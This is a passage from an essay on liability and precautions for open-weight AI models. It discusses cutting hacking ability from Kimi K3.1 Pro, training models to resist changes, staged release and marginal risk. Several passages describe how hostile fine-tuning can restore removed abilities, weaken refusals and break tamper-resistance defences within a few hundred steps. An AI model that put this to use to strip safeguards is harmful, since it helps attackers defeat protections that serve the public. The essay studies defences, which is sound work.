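| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The rest of the new training had evidently improved the model's hacking far more than the cuts reduced it, probably because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one.

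Harmful knowledge may be easier to separate out in biology than in programming. Thinking Machines suggests that dangerous biological knowledge depends largely on particular findings and protocols, which a model learns from specific documents. A developer can remove those documents from the training data, but it can't remove programming from a model it sells mainly to programmers.

K3.1 Pro remained very good at ordinary work. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model, at 66.4%. Measuring how the cuts affected its coding ability would require comparing the coding scores of the two K3.1 versions. The cuts also made the model less useful to security researchers who test their employers' systems, since they need the same skill as an attacker.

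The 81% figure is for the model as Moonshot released it. Someone could fine-tune it on the missing material, and if that quickly restored the lost 9.5 points, the cuts would do little more than inconvenience a serious attacker.

### Training a model to resist changes

Other researchers try to protect a finished model by training it so that later fine-tuning has less effect. One approach is to simulate an attack during training, see how the model changes, and adjust the weights so that similar attacks work less well.

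Defences against harmful fine-tuning have worked poorly so far. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. A defence may work well against the attacks its inventors thought of but fail against a slightly different one. Defences that survive repeated fine-tuning also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

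A court would therefore have little reason to call a model defective just because it lacked this kind of training. If the company advertised such a defence and outsiders could break it in an hour, it might even mislead people who relied on it.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A developer can learn more about misuse by widening access gradually. Thinking Machines proposes first letting a limited group send requests to the model, then giving the public monitored access, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. The company also sells a service for fine-tuning models that stay on its own machines. Such a service lets the provider see how people would retrain a model before anyone has a copy.

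Staged release can give defenders a head start. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which let a small group of organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems before the public had access. Early access helps people like the neighbour less, because they can't install a patch against sexual images.

The main drawback of staged release is delay, though it is also somewhat unfair to people outside the chosen group. Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify each step. Without a rule for this, a developer could go through the stages on schedule and ignore what it learned.

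Developers can also use technical compromises, such as keeping part of a model on their own servers while users run the rest. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can often reconstruct small hidden parts, and that constant communication between the two parts slows the model down.

Withholding the weights stops people from fine-tuning them on their own computers, unless somebody steals them. It also removes the benefits of open weights, including private use in hospitals and independent safety research. The protection may last only months, though defenders can still do a good deal in that time. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

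The principle that "ought implies can" holds that people are only obliged to do what they are able to do. It never fully excuses a developer, because a developer can always prevent abuse by withholding the model. The developer can argue only that preventing the abuse would have meant giving up too much. That argument is reasonable for a model that helps millions of people and occasionally helps a fraudster, but not for one that would let a novice make a biological weapon.

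### Is added harm the right baseline?

Developers often defend a release by pointing to its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. Wallace and colleagues found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. Thinking Machines made a similar comparison for Inkling, but also considered whether the model might make harmful abilities easier to use.

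How much Kimi K3 added to existing AI capabilities for exploiting software flaws depends heavily on which models it is compared with. British and American government institutes tested it on this skill. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports a score of 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* indicates had been the best open-weight model on that test. K3 therefore improved on earlier open models but added nothing beyond the best closed models, which gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 tasks on a browser component, while K3 never did.

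But the testers had switched off the safeguards on the American closed models, which the public can't do. A criminal choosing between K3 and a monitored service that blocks many attacks would gain more from K3 than the second comparison suggests.

A good reason to judge developers by marginal risk is that they control only the difference their own releases make. If the hobbyist would otherwise have used a rival's model, withholding the company's model would only have deprived artists of a useful tool. It also seems harsh to blame the hundredth developer of an ordinary image model as much as the first.

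However, comparing a model with its latest rival can hide how fast abilities grow. K3.1 Pro scored no higher than DeepSeek's rival model on Moonshot's test, but nearly 48 points higher than K3, which Moonshot had released about three months earlier. Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one even if every release looks acceptable. Zhang adds that developers often struggle to agree on a baseline.

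In other areas, people rarely accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. A bar that keeps serving a drunk customer who is about to drive home is still to blame even if the bar next door would have served him too.

Marginal risk is more useful for deciding whether to publish a model than for deciding whom to blame afterwards. A regulator or developer considering a release has to compare the world with the model to the world without it, including the effect on later releases. Once somebody has been hurt, it is fairer to ask what a careful developer would have done with the same model. If the company could have removed the sexual images cheaply and effectively, a competitor's carelessness is a poor excuse for leaving them in. The competitor could still matter when a court asks whether a safer design would have prevented the injury, since the hobbyist might have switched to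 the competitor's model.

### What a careful developer could have done, and when

It would be unfair to judge a 2022 release by methods invented in 2026, so the table lists when the main precautions became realistic.

| Date | Precaution | Why a developer could reasonably consider it by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Staged release | OpenAI first held back the full version of GPT-2 |
| 2022 | Filtering sexual images from training data | Developers of image models had already published work on filtering |
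| October 2023 | Treating refusals as removable, and warning modifiers | Research that Tse and colleagues cite showed that even harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusals |
| August 2025 | Hostile fine-tuning before release | Wallace and colleagues published a worked example |
| August 2025 | Thorough filtering of biological threats | O'Brien and colleagues showed that it could survive long attacks |
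| November 2026 | Suppressing knowledge during training | Glarou and Jaggi tested it on small models, so it is too early to expect it of everyone |

The dates for testing and filtering matter most. A developer that published a large language model in 2024 without testing a maliciously fine-tuned version did what almost every other developer did. That is some defence, though courts sometimes find a whole industry careless. By late 2026 the same omission is much harder to excuse in a company that can afford the test. That stricter judgment doesn't apply to a student with one graphics card. Tse and colleagues would also ask for much lighter checks on a small model that adds no new danger.

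If the company in the invented case published its image model in 2026, it had known about data filtering for years. Whether it should have filtered depends on how much filtering would have helped, and the best evidence on that comes from text, not images. Casper and colleagues still list filtering across different kinds of data as an unsolved problem.

### Harms that look like ordinary use

Filtering training data works best when harm depends on specialised knowledge that few other people need. Casper and colleagues find that it can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field, but is much less effective against narrow topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. Bengio and colleagues similarly think it may be better at preventing a model from helping with weapons than from producing offensive text.

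Phishing emails are an extreme case because they can be identical to legitimate ones. A fraudster might tell an accounts department that a supplier has changed banks and ask for payment to a new account, and a real supplier might send exactly the same message. The developer can't filter out this ability without also removing business correspondence, and a refusal would annoy honest suppliers. The fraudster doesn't need to fine-tune the model, because it can already write the email. Withholding the weights would hardly help either, since older models already write such emails well.

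The developer can't take any worthwhile precaution against such harms in the model itself. It would be wrong to call the model defective for writing a plausible letter, even if the developer expected many frauds. Banks and employers are better placed to prevent these frauds, for example by calling a supplier before changing its account number.

Making sexual images of real people is wrong when they haven't consented, and you can't tell from a picture whether they have. But the company can leave *all* sexual images out of the training data. The model would lose some lawful uses, such as erotic art and perhaps some medical illustration, and it might draw ordinary human bodies less well. Those losses are real, but far smaller than the losses from removing all business letters.

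Hacking falls somewhere between these cases. Moonshot's results suggest that a developer can remove a little of a model's hacking ability without ruining the model, but perhaps not enough to stop a determined attacker.

### Tests that would settle the question

In the earlier cost comparison, filtering was worthwhile if it stopped more than four of the hundred people who would use the model to abuse someone. Researchers could look for evidence that filtering exceeds this threshold, but existing studies measure how many steps or tokens an attacker needs, not how many people would give up.

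A first step toward an answer would be to train two versions of an image model that differ only in whether the training data includes sexual images. Independent teams could then try to restore the missing ability using lawful pictures of consenting adults, with budgets such as $50, $500 and $5,000. Before the test, the developer would describe each team's skill, time and resources, as Zhang proposes. If every team succeeded with $50, filtering would probably stop almost nobody.

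The second part is harder, because researchers would have to find out how many real abusers have that much money and patience. They could compare how many abusive versions appear on hosting sites after filtered and unfiltered releases of similar quality and popularity. As with use restrictions, they would also need to check whether total abuse fell or moved to other models.

Moonshot has trained K3.1 Pro both with and without the cuts, so a simpler experiment would be to let outsiders fine-tune both versions on the same hacking material under controlled conditions. If the 9.5-point gap disappeared after a few hours of fine-tuning, a court should give the cuts little weight as a safeguard. If it lasted through weeks of expensive training, other developers would have a much weaker excuse for not making similar cuts. The outsiders should repeat the test with web search switched on, since a real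 attacker would have it.
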